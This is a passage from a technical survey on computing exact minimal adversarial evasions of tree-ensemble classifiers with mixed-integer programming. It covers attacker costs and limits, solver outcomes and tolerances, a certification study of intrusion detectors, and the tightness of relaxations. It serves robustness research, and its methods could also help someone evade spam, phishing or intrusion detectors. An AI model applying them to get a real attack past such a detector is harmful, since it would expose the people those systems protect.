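- Infrastructure feature: 8 − 4p₁ − 4p₂

Allagan and colleagues found exact minimum-cost evasions without a MILP by trying combinations of edits in order of increasing cost until one evaded the model. The median cost was 2 for a random forest, two boosted models and a logistic regression. This search is practical when the minimum cost is this low, but the number of combinations to try grows quickly as that cost rises.

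Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on how much the attacker would gain. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models attackers who have a limited budget and who value some examples more than others. It reports that training a model against attackers with a fixed cost limit is, in some scenarios, a poor defence against attackers who care about gain. The evasion program needs no new terms to account for gain. If its objective is in the same units as the gain, an attack is worthwhile when the optimal objective value is smaller than the gain.

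Adding up the attacker's effort feature by feature overcounts it when one action changes several features, as a new server might change both the IP count and the distance that traffic travels. We can correct this by giving the action a 0/1 variable. The objective then counts the action's effort once, and a constraint on each affected feature allows it to change only if the variable equals 1.

### Limits on what the attacker can change

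Costs make some changes unattractive, while limits rule them out. The table shows what the common limits do to the program.

| Limit | Effect on the program |
|---|---|
| Fixed feature | All its predicate variables become constants |
| One-way change | The predicate variables on the forbidden side become constants |
| Whole-number feature | Different interval costs, and sometimes fewer predicate variables |
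| One-hot group | One equation |
| If-then rule | One inequality, and sometimes a new predicate variable |
| Outlier limit | A second set of trees and one inequality |
| Linear relation | One inequality, plus a continuous variable and two inequalities for each feature involved |

If the attacker cannot change a feature, we fix its predicate variables at their original values. In the two-tree example, fixing b means setting q = 1, which leaves only (1.8, 0). Fixing a instead sets p₁ = p₂ = 1, so both trees output −1, the program has no solution, and the attacker cannot evade the model. Such limits can make the problem much smaller. In Zaro's intrusion-detection program, for instance, the attacker controls only 42 of 82 features.

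If a feature can only rise, every predicate with a threshold at or below x is already false and must stay false, so its variable is 0. If the feature can only fall, the variables for all thresholds above x are 1. Parmentier and Vidal used such limits in their experiments, where a person's age could not decrease and their sex could not change. In malware detection, an attacker can easily add unused libraries to a program but can't easily remove the ones it needs. An upper cap also fixes variables. For example, if feature a can rise to at most 1.5, then p₂ = 1.

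An infinite weight has to enter the program as a constraint of this kind, because using it as a cost would make the formula subtract infinity from infinity. In a stricter schedule by Allagan and colleagues, for example, phishers cannot make infrastructure features fully legitimate. If such a feature starts at −1, we would set p₂ = 1, which reduces its cost term to 4 − 4p₁.

Some features, such as the number of sentences in a message, take only whole-number values. For these features, c_m is the cost of reaching the nearest whole number in the interval, and thresholds with no whole number between them can share a predicate variable. If a is a whole number in the two-tree example, passing the threshold of 1.8 requires raising a to 2. Changing a alone then gives an L1 distance of 2, the same as (1, 1). The program doesn't need an integer variable for a, because the solver still chooses only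 between intervals.

**One-hot groups.** Models often represent a category, such as a country, by a group of 0/1 features of which exactly one equals 1. The solver would otherwise be free to return an input with two countries or none. Kantchelian and colleagues prevent this with a single equation. Let pᵢ be 1 when the i-th of G features equals 0. Then:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_G = G − 1

Switching from one country to another changes two of the features, so the L0 and L1 distances are both 2. To count it as one change, we can halve the weights in the group.

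**If-then rules** become linear inequalities. For example, a message with a PDF attachment must have an attachment. If p_pdf is 1 when the PDF feature is 0, and p_att is 1 when the attachment feature is 0, this rule is p_att ≤ p_pdf. Rules about numerical features work the same way, but a rule that uses a value at which the model has no threshold needs a new predicate variable for that value.

An attacker may also have to get past a detector of unusual inputs. Parmentier and Vidal include an isolation forest, a set of random trees in which unusual inputs tend to reach a leaf after only a few splits. They encode its trees like those of the classifier and require the average depth of the leaves the input reaches to exceed a minimum. This constraint is linear because each leaf variable is multiplied by a constant, the leaf's depth.

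The limit is meant to keep advice to people realistic, and its minimum depth counts 10% of the training data as outliers. On credit-card data, none of the smallest changes met the limit, and imposing it raised the distance from 0.03 to 0.56. On online news data, all the smallest changes already met it, and the distance stayed at 0.01. Distances computed without such a limit can therefore greatly understate the effort an attacker needs, but do not always.

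### Relations between feature values

All the limits above keep or remove whole boxes, so the interval costs remain exact. A relation such as "the mean packet length is at most the maximum" can instead cut through a box. For example, a box where both lengths lie between 100 and 200 bytes contains some points that satisfy the relation and others that violate it. To enforce such a relation, the program must include the values themselves as continuous variables that agree with the predicates.

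Mistry, Letsios and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded*, give a way to link the two without big-M constants. They needed feature values because their objective penalises inputs that are far from the training data. For a feature with value v between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, write τ₀ = L and τ_{K+1} = U. The links are:

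- v ≥ L + Σ (τᵢ − τ_{i−1})(1 − pᵢ)
- v ≤ U − Σ (τ_{i+1} − τᵢ) pᵢ

Both sums run from i = 1 to K and telescope like the cost formula. In interval m, they reduce to τ_m ≤ v ≤ τ_{m+1}.

Suppose that a is the mean packet length and b the maximum, in some unit in which both lie between 0 and 3. The two-tree program then needs these constraints:

- a ≥ (1 − p₁) + 0.8(1 − p₂)
- a ≤ 3 − 0.8p₁ − 1.2p₂
- b ≥ 1 − q
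- b ≤ 3 − 2q
- a ≤ b

The point (1.8, 0) is no longer allowed, since the mean would exceed the maximum. The closest allowed point under L1 is now (1, 1), at a distance of 2 instead of 1.8.

The relation also affects the objective. In the box with a ≥ 1.8 and b ≥ 1, the closest point to the original input is (1.8, 1), which breaks the relation. The closest allowed point is (1.8, 1.8), with an L1 cost of 3.6, but the interval costs add up to only 2.8. The interval costs never exceed the true cost, so if we keep them, the optimum is a lower bound on the minimal distance but may be too small.

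For an exact answer, the objective has to use the continuous variables directly. L1 remains linear if each feature gets a variable u with u ≥ v − x and u ≥ x − v, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. L-infinity works the same way, with a single variable t in place of every u. L0 needs a 0/1 variable for each feature to indicate whether it has moved, and a big-M constraint links that variable to the feature's value. The squares in L2 can no longer be precomputed, so the objective becomes quadratic. Solvers such as Gurobi accept quadratic objectives, but the program is no longer a MILP.

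Some relations aren't linear. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) gives xᵢ/xⱼ ≤ x_k as an example. Multiplying out the fraction gives a product of two variables, which a linear program cannot contain. Network data has many such relations. For example, a flow's bytes per second equal its total bytes divided by its duration. This relation is linear if the attacker can't change the duration. The maximum of two features is easier to handle, because one extra 0/1 variable can record which is larger.

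Heuristic attacks can handle non-linear relations directly. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes two, OptAttack and AdversSpam, which use COBYLA, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to change an input step by step under linear and non-linear constraints. Like other heuristic attacks, they give only an upper bound on the minimal distance. If the exact program cannot express a relation, we can leave that relation out. This gives the attacker more freedom than in reality, so the program's minimal distance is a lower bound on the distance the real attacker must cover.

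## What each solver answer proves

A method for minimal evasion is exact if, given enough time, it returns r*. Its answer consists of an evading example at distance r* and a proof that no closer one exists. A solver that stops early may still have proved something useful. An exact answer holds only for the model's trees and decision threshold, the norm, and the limits on the attacker that are encoded in the program.

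### The possible outcomes

| Solver's answer | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Optimal, with value z | r* = z |
| Infeasible | No evading example exists within the attacker's limits |
| Time limit, with incumbent U and best bound L | L ≤ r* ≤ U |
| Time limit, with best bound L only | Any evading example is at distance L or more, but there may be none |
| Time limit, with neither | Nothing |

Under L2 the program minimises the squared distance, so we take square roots of U and L first.

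If a program is infeasible, there truly is no adversarial example for that input, as Chen, Wang and colleagues put it. If the attacker can change every feature freely, infeasibility means that the model gives every possible input the same class, which is rare for a trained model. In practice, infeasibility comes from limits on the attacker or from a fixed budget. With several classes, an infeasible program rules out only its own target class. If some of the remaining programs run out of time, r* lies between the smallest lower bound and the smallest incumbent across all the remaining programs.

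Solvers also return status codes that the table doesn't list. Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* includes "infeasible or unbounded", which for this program always means infeasible, because the distance being minimized cannot be negative. The "suboptimal" code comes with a solution that isn't proven optimal, so it gives only an upper bound. The "numeric" code means the solver stopped because of numerical difficulties, and it proves nothing.

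A time limit can leave a comparison between models unproven. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model on evading examples to make it more robust, and the solver was still searching after a day on a six-core processor. They then started the solver from a solution found by a fast heuristic and reported the best solution found after an hour, which gives only an upper bound on the minimal evasion distance. Under L1, L2 and L-infinity, these upper bounds were smaller than the original model's exact distances, so the hardened model was easier to evade. Under L0, the hardened model appeared more robust than the previous best, a support vector machine, but that ranking is unproven because the support vector machine's distances also came from a heuristic and the true distances for either model could be smaller.

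### The gap

Solvers express the distance between the two bounds as a relative gap:

gap = |U − L| / |U|

If the incumbent is at distance 0.25 and the best bound is 0.20, the gap is 0.05/0.25, or 20%, so the true minimum r* is at most 20% below the incumbent's distance. If the objective is squared L2 distance, a 20% gap means that r* is at least √0.8 ≈ 0.894 times the incumbent's distance, or at most about 11% below it.

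An incumbent can be optimal even when the gap is large. In the toy spam filter, a solver that stopped after finding the solution with objective value 3 would have a best bound of 2.56 and a gap of about 15%, although 3 is the optimum. According to Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, the solver often finds the best solution early and uses the remaining time to raise the lower bound.

By default, Gurobi stops and reports an optimal solution once the gap falls below 10⁻⁴, according to its *MIPGap* page. An "optimal" distance of 0.25 therefore proves only that r* is at least 0.249975. The difference hardly matters for measuring robustness, but someone who needs the exact optimum has to lower *MIPGap*.

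### Asking about a budget instead

The budget version has only a yes-or-no answer. For L1, it adds a single constraint that the cost expression is at most the budget ε. For L2, the limit is ε². For L-infinity, we can fix variables instead. A feature with original value x cannot reach any threshold above x + ε, so the predicate variables for those thresholds are 1. The variables for thresholds at or below x − ε are 0.

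In the two-tree example, the original input is (0, 0), and the thresholds are 1 and 1.8 on a and 1 on b. A budget of 0.9 fixes all three variables, which leaves only the original box, so no search is needed to show that the program is infeasible. A budget of 1.2 fixes only p₂, and the solver can find the evasion at (1, 1).

Checking whether an evading example exists within a fixed budget requires no objective, so the solver can stop at the first one it finds. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this feasibility problem is potentially much easier than finding the optimum. The minimal-distance program can also settle budget questions before it finishes. An incumbent at 0.25 and a best bound of 0.20 prove that evasion is possible for every budget of 0.25 or more and impossible for every budget below 0.20.

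Which version to use depends on the quantity we want. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) distinguish two such quantities in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. Adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no evading example within the budget, needs only yes-or-no answers. Empirical robustness, the average distance to the nearest evading example, needs r* for every input. To save time, they sometimes let the attack change only a small set of features. An evading example found this way is genuine, but a "no" from the restricted program is inconclusive because the attacker might succeed by changing other features.

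Repeated budget questions can recover r*. Suppose that r* is 0.21 and we know only that it lies between 0 and 1:

| Budget | Evading example? | r* lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | yes | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | no | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | no | 0.1875 and 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | yes | 0.1875 and 0.21875 |

Each question halves the interval, so ten questions narrow it to about 0.001. Chen and colleagues used ten steps with their own verifier, whose result is sometimes inconclusive. The search still gives a valid lower bound if we raise the lower end only after a proven "no".

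For L-infinity, binary search can find r* exactly. The largest change in a minimal evasion always takes some feature to one of its thresholds, so r* is one of the distances between a feature's original value and its thresholds. We can sort these distances and search the list, which takes at most 16 solver queries even for a model with 63,000 distinct thresholds.

### Where exactness can fail

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but the solver and the model both use rounded numbers. Rounding can affect the result when a solution lies right at a threshold. Minimal evasions always do, because moving any further would increase the distance from the original input.

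Threshold tests split feature values into half-open intervals, so the minimum distance may be an infimum, a limit that no evading input reaches. If a node tests a < 1.8, an input that has to rise to fail the test can stop at exactly 1.8. An input that has to fall to pass it has no closest point, since 1.799 is closer than 1.79, and so on. Kantchelian and colleagues deal with this by stepping 10⁻⁴ past the threshold. Chen and colleagues write their tests with ≤, which moves the problem to features that have to rise, so the program must use the same convention as the model. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), which covers training trees, also adds a small value because a MILP cannot express a strict inequality directly.

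The guard of 10⁻⁴ is negligible for most models, but on a dataset of spam web pages, Chen and colleagues found an average r* of 0.00076, and the guard is 13% of that. The guard can also overshoot the intended box. If a feature has thresholds at 0.50000 and 0.50005, a step of 10⁻⁴ below the upper one lands below both.

The mislabel constraint also allows ties, where the score is exactly zero, so the optimum may belong to a point that doesn't evade. It is then only a lower bound on r*. Requiring a positive margin can exclude real evasions with scores just above zero, in which case the optimum is only an upper bound. In a forest with an even number of voting trees, a margin of 0.5 removes only the ties, because the score is always a whole number.

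**Solver tolerances.** Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default values. A solution may violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and a variable counts as a whole number if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. The second tolerance can matter more here. If a predicate variable is 0.00001 instead of 0, a tree that tests it at the root can give a weight of 0.00001 to leaves on the wrong side. If those leaves differ from the correct ones by 1, a thousand such trees can shift the score by 0.01. The solver might then accept a box whose real score is −0.01. (Big-M constants would make this worse: with M = 10⁶, the same error lets a quantity that should be 0 rise to almost 10.)

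Gurobi describes a gray zone of solutions that violate a constraint very slightly. The solver may accept such a solution if it finds one, but does not search for them, so it can report the same program as feasible in one run and infeasible in another. For these cases, Gurobi recommends tightening the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹. We can also multiply the mislabel constraint by a constant, because the tolerances are absolute. This helps with boosted models that have low learning rates and therefore very small leaf values.

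Many models store numbers in single precision (32 bits, or about seven significant digits), while solvers typically use 64 bits. Near 10,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a point 10⁻⁴ below a threshold of that size rounds back to the threshold and the evasion fails. A safer choice is the next 32-bit number below the threshold.

Rounding also affects the sum of the leaf values. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on neural networks, gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double. It argues that verifiers should target the deployed model instead of an idealised full-precision one. VoTE, the tree verifier in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), copies scikit-learn's arithmetic for this reason. It uses 32-bit numbers and sums the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees,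 whereas other libraries may divide each output first.

### Checking the answers

The remedy for false evasions is to run every solution through the real model. If the class changes, the point is a genuine evading example and its measured distance is an upper bound on r*, whatever errors the solver made. If the class stays the same, we first try a point slightly further inside the box. If that fails too, we can exclude the box and solve again. For example, this constraint removes the box with p₁ = 0, p₂ = 1 and q = 0 and no other:

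p₁ + (1 − p₂) + q ≥ 1

This check works only for answers that include a point. When the solver reports that a program is infeasible, or that no closer point exists, we have nothing to run through the model. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that there is no simple way to check that a MILP solution is optimal, and that the company cannot provide a mathematical proof that it is.

A new mode of the open-source solver SCIP gives stronger guarantees by solving MILPs with rational data without any tolerances (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). It can also write a certificate of its bounds for an independent program to check. The evasion program can be solved this way because its thresholds and leaf values are floating-point numbers, which are all rational. The certificate would still apply to exact sums of leaf values, which can differ from the rounded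 sums in the deployed model when a score is very close to zero.

### A worked case: certifying intrusion detectors

Zaro's study of intrusion detectors combines these answers into a result about a whole model. It tested a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees with depth 8, both trained to separate attacks from benign traffic in the corrected version of the public CIC-IDS2017 dataset. The study set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of benign flows (records of single network connections) would raise an alarm.

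The attacker could change 42 features, such as the number, size and timing of the packets it sent, but not the server's replies or the protocol flags. The L-infinity budgets were 0.2 and 0.5 on a standardised logarithmic scale. A budget of 0.2 lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, and a budget of 0.5 lets it multiply the feature by about five. The program kept whole-number features whole and each minimum, mean and maximum in order.

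Zaro solved the budget version for up to 200 flows from each of six attack families, with each of five random seeds. It counted a flow as certified if the program was infeasible. Across all runs, the solver found 55 evasions that also worked on the real model. Another 49 flows remained undecided because the solver ran out of time or returned a point that the real model still detected. The lower rate in the table counts the undecided flows as evasions, and the upper rate counts them as detections.

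| Detector | Budget | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.2 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Random forest | 0.5 | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 0.2 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| XGBoost | 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The undecided flows therefore leave at most half a percentage point of doubt. At the smaller budget, Zaro's heuristic search based on the trees' thresholds left XGBoost with a detection rate of 99.7%, which is below the certified minimum of 100.0%. No attack can do that on the same flows under the same rules, so the two experiments must have differed, perhaps because the heuristic's figure includes flows that the detector missed before any change.

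The certificates cover changes to features, including some that may be impossible in real traffic, because the program left out non-linear relations such as the one between bytes per second and duration. This doesn't weaken the certified rates, but some of the 55 evasions may not correspond to any sequence of packets. Zaro suggests that the trees may be robust because many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, but did not test this.

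The certificates also don't cover new kinds of attack, which can lie far outside the boxes around known ones. Zaro retrained the detectors with one attack family left out at a time and then tested them on that family. On average, the random forest detected 76.2% of the unseen attacks and XGBoost only 40.2%. XGBoost's rate was 10% for port scans and 4% for password-guessing attacks. Both models had detected 99.7% of the strongest attacks tried at budgets up to 0.2, so their robustness scores could not be used to predict which would do better on an unseen family. On a second dataset, the averages were 83.3% for the random forest and 71.0% for XGBoost, still well below their robustness scores.

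## How tight the linear relaxation is

The first linear relaxation gives the solver a lower bound on r*. If this bound equaled r*, the solver could stop as soon as it found an evading example at that distance. On trained models the first bound is usually far below r*, so the solver has to raise it by splitting the problem.

### Why a loose relaxation means a long search

Branch and bound has to split every branch whose bound is below r*, however good the incumbent is. Each split fixes one variable, which often raises the bound only slightly. If every path needs 20 splits before its bound reaches r*, the search must process about a million branches. Parmentier and Vidal therefore say that a good model needs a strong relaxation as well as few binary variables and limited symmetry.

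The two-tree example shows how the bound rises. The original input is (0, 0), with a score of −2. Under L-infinity, the closest evading example is (1, 1), at distance 1. The variables p₁, p₂ and q stand for a < 1, a < 1.8 and b < 1. The solver might proceed as follows:

1. The first relaxation sets p₁ = p₂ = 2/3 and gives a bound of 0.6.
2. With p₂ = 0 (a ≥ 1.8), the bound is 1.8. The point (1.8, 0) attains it and becomes the incumbent.
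3. With p₂ = 1 (a < 1.8), the bound is 0.67. The solution is still fractional, so the solver splits this branch on p₁.
4. With p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 1 (a < 1), both trees output −1, so this branch has no solution.
5. With p₂ = 1 and p₁ = 0 (1 ≤ a < 1.8), the bound is 1. The point (1, 1) attains it, so it is optimal.

The bound of 0.6 comes from mixing two thirds of the original input with one third of (1.8, 1). Their scores are −2 and +4, which average to 0 with these weights, so the mixture satisfies the mislabel constraint. Feature a moves by a third of 1.8 on average, which is 0.6. Step 3 excludes the point (1.8, 1), and the best remaining mixture is one third of the original input and two thirds of (1, 1), which raises the bound to 0.67.

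Starting with (1, 1) as the incumbent would not by itself eliminate any of these steps, because the lower bounds of 0.6 and 0.67 are both below 1. Splitting on q first would solve the problem with three relaxations instead of five, because the branch with q = 0 gives a lower bound of 1, which (1, 1) attains, and the branch with q = 1 gives 1.2.

The other distances also have loose relaxations in this example:

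| Distance | First relaxation | True minimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.67 | 1 | 67% |
| L1 | 0.93 | 1.8 | 52% |
| Squared L2 | 1.33 | 2 | 67% |
| L-infinity | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |

L0 has an advantage here because the number of changed features is always an integer, so the solver can round the lower bound of 0.67 up to 1, which is the optimum.

### How loose it is on trained models

Chen and colleagues solved the full program and its first relaxation for boosted models on nine datasets, using L-infinity distances. They trained each model with the standard method and again with a robust one, which chooses splits by how well they work under worst-case input changes. The table gives the average relaxed bound as a share of the average r*, and the relaxation's solving time as a share of the full program's.

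| Dataset | Bound, standard | Bound, robust | Time, standard | Time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30% | 20% | 75% | 89% |
| Covtype | 18% | 12% | 43% | 52% |
| Diabetes | 31% | 31% | 43% | 38% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 21% | 10% | 78% | 83% |
| HIGGS | 13% | 4% | 74% | 92% |
| Ijcnn1 | 27% | 25% | 58% | 50% |
| MNIST | 27% | 7% | 90% | 84% |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 28% | 12% | 50% | 44% |
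| Webspam | 26% | 16% | 84% | 72% |

The relaxed bound was at most about 31% of r*, and on the robust HIGGS model it was about 4%. (Some of the averages have only one significant digit, so the percentages are approximate.) The relaxed bound was also a poor guide to which model was more robust. On HIGGS, robust training tripled the average r*, from 0.0028 to 0.0084, but the relaxed bound fell slightly, from 0.00035 to 0.00031.

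The relaxation also didn't save much time. It typically took about three quarters as long to solve as the full program, so it is a bad substitute for the exact answer.

These times also suggest that loose bounds need not lead to long searches. Plain branch and bound would have to split a great many branches to close gaps this wide, yet the full program never took more than about 2.6 times as long to solve as the relaxation. This is probably because solvers fix variables and add their own inequalities before they branch, so the search starts from a tighter relaxation than the first one.

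### A fractional corner in a single tree

The feasible region of a linear program is a shape with flat sides, and if an optimum exists, at least one corner is optimal. Fractional solutions therefore arise when some corners have fractional values. One formulation is tighter than another if its relaxation allows fewer fractional points.

By this standard, the tree constraints from 2016 are already fairly good. *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* (Mišić, 2017) uses tree constraints with the same relaxation and proves that its formulation is tighter than a standard alternative, which treats each leaf as a product of the comparisons on its path and turns each product into linear inequalities separately. If a comparison has the value ½, the alternative allows two leaves on its true side to be ½ each, whereas the node inequalities limit their sum to ½.

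Even so, Biggs and Perakis found a fractional corner in a tree with one feature and two splits. The tree first tests x < 5 and then, if that is true, x < 2. Write p₁ for x < 2 and p₂ for x < 5, and let ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃ be the leaves for x below 2, from 2 to 5, and from 5 upwards. The constraints are:

- ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ = p₂ and ℓ₃ = 1 − p₂
- ℓ₁ ≤ p₁ and ℓ₂ ≤ 1 − p₁
- p₁ ≤ p₂

The fractional corner is p₁ = p₂ = ½, ℓ₁ = 0 and ℓ₂ = ℓ₃ = ½. The leaf variables place half of the input in the middle leaf and half in the top one. None of it is below 2, so p₁ should be 0, but the constraints allow p₁ = ½.

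This inconsistency makes the distance too small. If the original value is 0, the L1 distance is 5 − 2p₁ − 3p₂, which equals 2.5 at this corner. The middle leaf is at distance 2 and the top leaf at distance 5, so a half-and-half mixture of the two would have distance 3.5.

A formulation is ideal if every corner of its relaxation has whole numbers wherever the program requires them. An ideal formulation needs no branching, because a linear program over its relaxation always has an optimum at one of these corners. The corner above shows that the 2016 constraints are not ideal even for a single tree.

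### Tighter descriptions of a tree

Biggs and Perakis propose three formulations that remove this corner.

**Union of polyhedra.** This formulation drops the predicate variables and keeps the feature value x as a continuous variable, with a 0/1 variable for each leaf. Each leaf is a box, and the bounds on x are averages of the boxes' lower and upper ends, weighted by the leaf variables. If x runs from 0 to 10, the constraints for the example are ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ = 1 and:

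2ℓ₂ + 5ℓ₃ ≤ x ≤ 2ℓ₁ + 5ℓ₂ + 10ℓ₃

At ℓ₂ = ℓ₃ = ½, x must be at least 3.5, which is the correct cost of the mixture. Biggs and Perakis prove that the formulation is ideal for one tree with any number of features. Each tree needs only two constraints per feature and one for the sum of its leaves, so a tree with five features and thousands of leaves took 11 constraints instead of 8,276.

The formulation is no longer ideal when trees share a feature. In one example, the first tree outputs 1 up to x = 1 and 4 above it, and the second outputs 2 up to x = 2 and 3 above it. At x = 1, the relaxation can place the first tree entirely in its upper leaf and split the second tree equally between its two leaves, which gives an average output of 3.25. The real average is 1.5 at x = 1 and 3 just above it.

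**Expset** (short for "expanded sets") keeps the predicate variables but puts more leaves into each node inequality. If x is below 2, it is also below 5, so p₁ = 1 rules out the top leaf as well as the middle one. The original constraint ℓ₂ ≤ 1 − p₁ becomes:

ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ ≤ 1 − p₁

The fractional corner violates this, since 1 is more than ½. Biggs and Perakis prove that expset is never looser than Mišić's formulation and that it is ideal for any number of trees that all use the same single feature.

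**Elbow** adds inequalities for paths that turn one way at a feature and later the other way at the same feature. The middle leaf lies between the two thresholds, so its variable can't exceed the difference between their predicate variables:

ℓ₂ ≤ p₂ − p₁

At the fractional corner the right side is 0, so ℓ₂ = ½ is impossible. The elbow formulation is also never looser than Mišić's. Neither expset nor elbow is always tighter than the other. This is because expset can also use splits in separate branches of a tree, while elbow removes some fractional corners that expset leaves. A program can include both sets of inequalities.

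Biggs and Perakis tested how quickly Gurobi could find the input with the highest predicted value. They used random forests with one to five features and about 2,900 leaves per tree. The table gives average times in seconds, counting unfinished runs as 1,800 seconds.

| Trees | Mišić | Union of polyhedra | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 49 | 8.5 | 37 |
| 16 | 1,111 | 103 | 914 |
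| 32 | 1,552 | 983 | 1,364 |

With 32 trees, 76% of the runs with Mišić's formulation were unfinished after half an hour, compared with 70% for elbow and 32% for the union of polyhedra. Expset had a tighter relaxation but was significantly slower, so it isn't in the table. Biggs and Perakis suspect that its longer inequalities slow the solver down. A tighter relaxation therefore doesn't guarantee a faster solution. On two real datasets, about concrete and red wine, the union of polyhedra did best with few trees and few features, while Mišić's formulation could be faster with more features.

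Kim (2022), in *Discrete Optimization Models and Techniques for Problems in Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics*, went further and found the tightest possible constraints for a single tree in terms of the predicate and leaf variables. Kim, Richard and Tawarmalani (2025), in *A Reciprocity Between Tree Ensemble Optimization and Multilinear Optimization*, later published this work. For any two thresholds τᵢ < τⱼ on a feature, each tree gets the inequality:

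(sum of the leaf variables whose boxes lie between τᵢ and τⱼ on that feature) ≤ pⱼ − pᵢ

Here the lower end can also be minus infinity, with pᵢ = 0, and the upper end can be infinity, with pⱼ = 1. These inequalities imply both expset and elbow. The drawback is that their number grows with the square of the number of thresholds, although many are redundant.

Kim compared the new formulation with Mišić's on ensembles of 100 to 500 trees trained on the concrete and wine data. The gap between the relaxation and the true maximum was 1.2 to 4.65 times as large with Mišić's formulation. Kim also tested transport problems in which tree ensembles predict the cost of each route. On the ten hardest problems with two types of goods, the average solving time was 2,294 seconds with the new constraints and 6,539 seconds with an extension of Mišić's. With three types of goods, the averages were 301 and 1,897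 seconds. The difference was smaller on 200 easier problems, which took 7.6 and 11.8 seconds on average.

The ensembles in these transport problems have only two or three features, so each tree tests the same feature many times. Evasion problems often involve hundreds of features and shallow trees. If a tree tests each feature at only one node, Kim's inequalities reduce to the original node inequalities, which already describe that tree as tightly as possible. Kim's inequalities would probably help less on images, where trees can split on any of 784 pixels, than on tables with ten columns.

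### Why the mislabel constraint leaves a gap

Perfect tree constraints would still not make the evasion program tight. Take the tree with splits at 5 and 2 again, with an original value of 0, and let its leaf values be −1, −1 and +1. Only the top leaf evades, so the minimal L1 distance is 5. The mislabel constraint is:

−ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ ≥ 0

Since the leaf variables sum to 1, this only requires ℓ₃ to be at least ½. The relaxation can therefore put half of the input in the original leaf and half in the top one, with p₁ = p₂ = ½. The objective value is then 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, half the true distance.

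This solution is a consistent mixture of two real inputs, unlike the fractional corner that Biggs and Perakis found. It therefore satisfies the expset and elbow inequalities, and x = 2.5 satisfies the union of polyhedra. Even an ideal formulation of the tree allows it, because the relaxation of any correct formulation includes all mixtures of real inputs. The mixture lies between two whole-number corners and becomes a corner itself only because the mislabel constraint cuts through the region at that point.

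The size of the gap depends on how strongly the distant box favours the other class. Suppose the original score is −s and an evading box at distance D has a score of S. The mixture needs a weight of only s/(s + S) on the evading box, so the relaxed distance is at most:

D · s/(s + S)

If the top leaf had the value +9 instead of +1, a weight of one tenth would be enough, and the bound would fall from 2.5 to 0.5. A box with a very high score can lower the bound even if it is much further away than the nearest evading example.

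The formula also applies to whole ensembles. In the two-tree example, the box at (1.8, 1) has a score of +4, so its weight is 2/6 and the bound is at most 0.6. The first relaxation already gives 0.6, so even a perfect description of both trees together would not raise the bound, although the true distance is 1.

Closing the gap requires constraints that combine the trees with the mislabel condition. This is simple for a single tree, where only the top leaf allows evasion, so we can set ℓ₃ = 1. In an ensemble, whether a leaf can take part in an evasion depends on the leaves that the input reaches in the other trees, and determining this can be as hard as the original problem.

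Excluding distant boxes also tightens the relaxation. Under L-infinity, given an incumbent at distance 1, the solver can ignore values of a above 1 and set p₂ = 1 from the start. This raises the first bound in the two-tree example from 0.6 to 0.67.

### Formulations from counterfactual explanation

The search for counterfactual explanations is the problem most closely related to evasion. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe Parmentier and Vidal's formulation for this problem as tight. They base this on a theorem that the formulation's linear relaxation is at least as tight as that of the 2015 program by Cui and colleagues. The theorem does not cover the 2016 encoding, which is also at least as tight as the 2015 program.

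Parmentier and Vidal's main innovation, one left-or-right variable for each level of a tree, doesn't tighten the relaxation. When fractions are allowed, this variable can always equal the share of the input that goes left at that level, so adding it excludes no solutions.

Tightness also depends on how the program measures distance. The version that Vidal and Ferry write out squares the change in each feature's value. In the one-tree example, the half-and-half mixture has x = 2.5, so its squared distance is 6.25. The 2016 encoding assigns a squared distance to each interval, so it averages the values for the two leaves, 0 and 25, and gets 12.5. The true value is 25, so the 2016 objective gives a tighter bound for this mixture.

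Other methods don't rely on linear relaxations. Vidal and Ferry summarise a 2026 comparison by Khouna and colleagues in which constraint programming was the most versatile method for finding counterfactuals. MaxSAT, which searches for the best solution to a set of logical conditions, did particularly well on forests whose trees each cast one vote. MILP remained competitive when the number of split thresholds was moderate and many queries used the same model.

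None of these papers tested whether tighter tree constraints speed up the 2016 evasion program. Biggs and Perakis mention robustness checks as a use for better bounds, but their experiments maximise predictions, as do Kim's on the concrete and wine data. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) still uses a standard formulation with a 0/1 variable for each leaf instead of the tighter constraints. A test on evasion would be easy to set up, because the expset, elbow and interval inequalities use the same predicate and leaf variables as the 2016 program and can be added to it directly.

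## How solving time grows with the model

A loose relaxation forces the solver to branch, and the number of branches can grow very quickly with model size. In published experiments, finding r* for a single input took from a hundredth of a second to more than an hour. Complexity theory explains why no known method is fast on every ensemble, but it does not predict which trained models will be slow.

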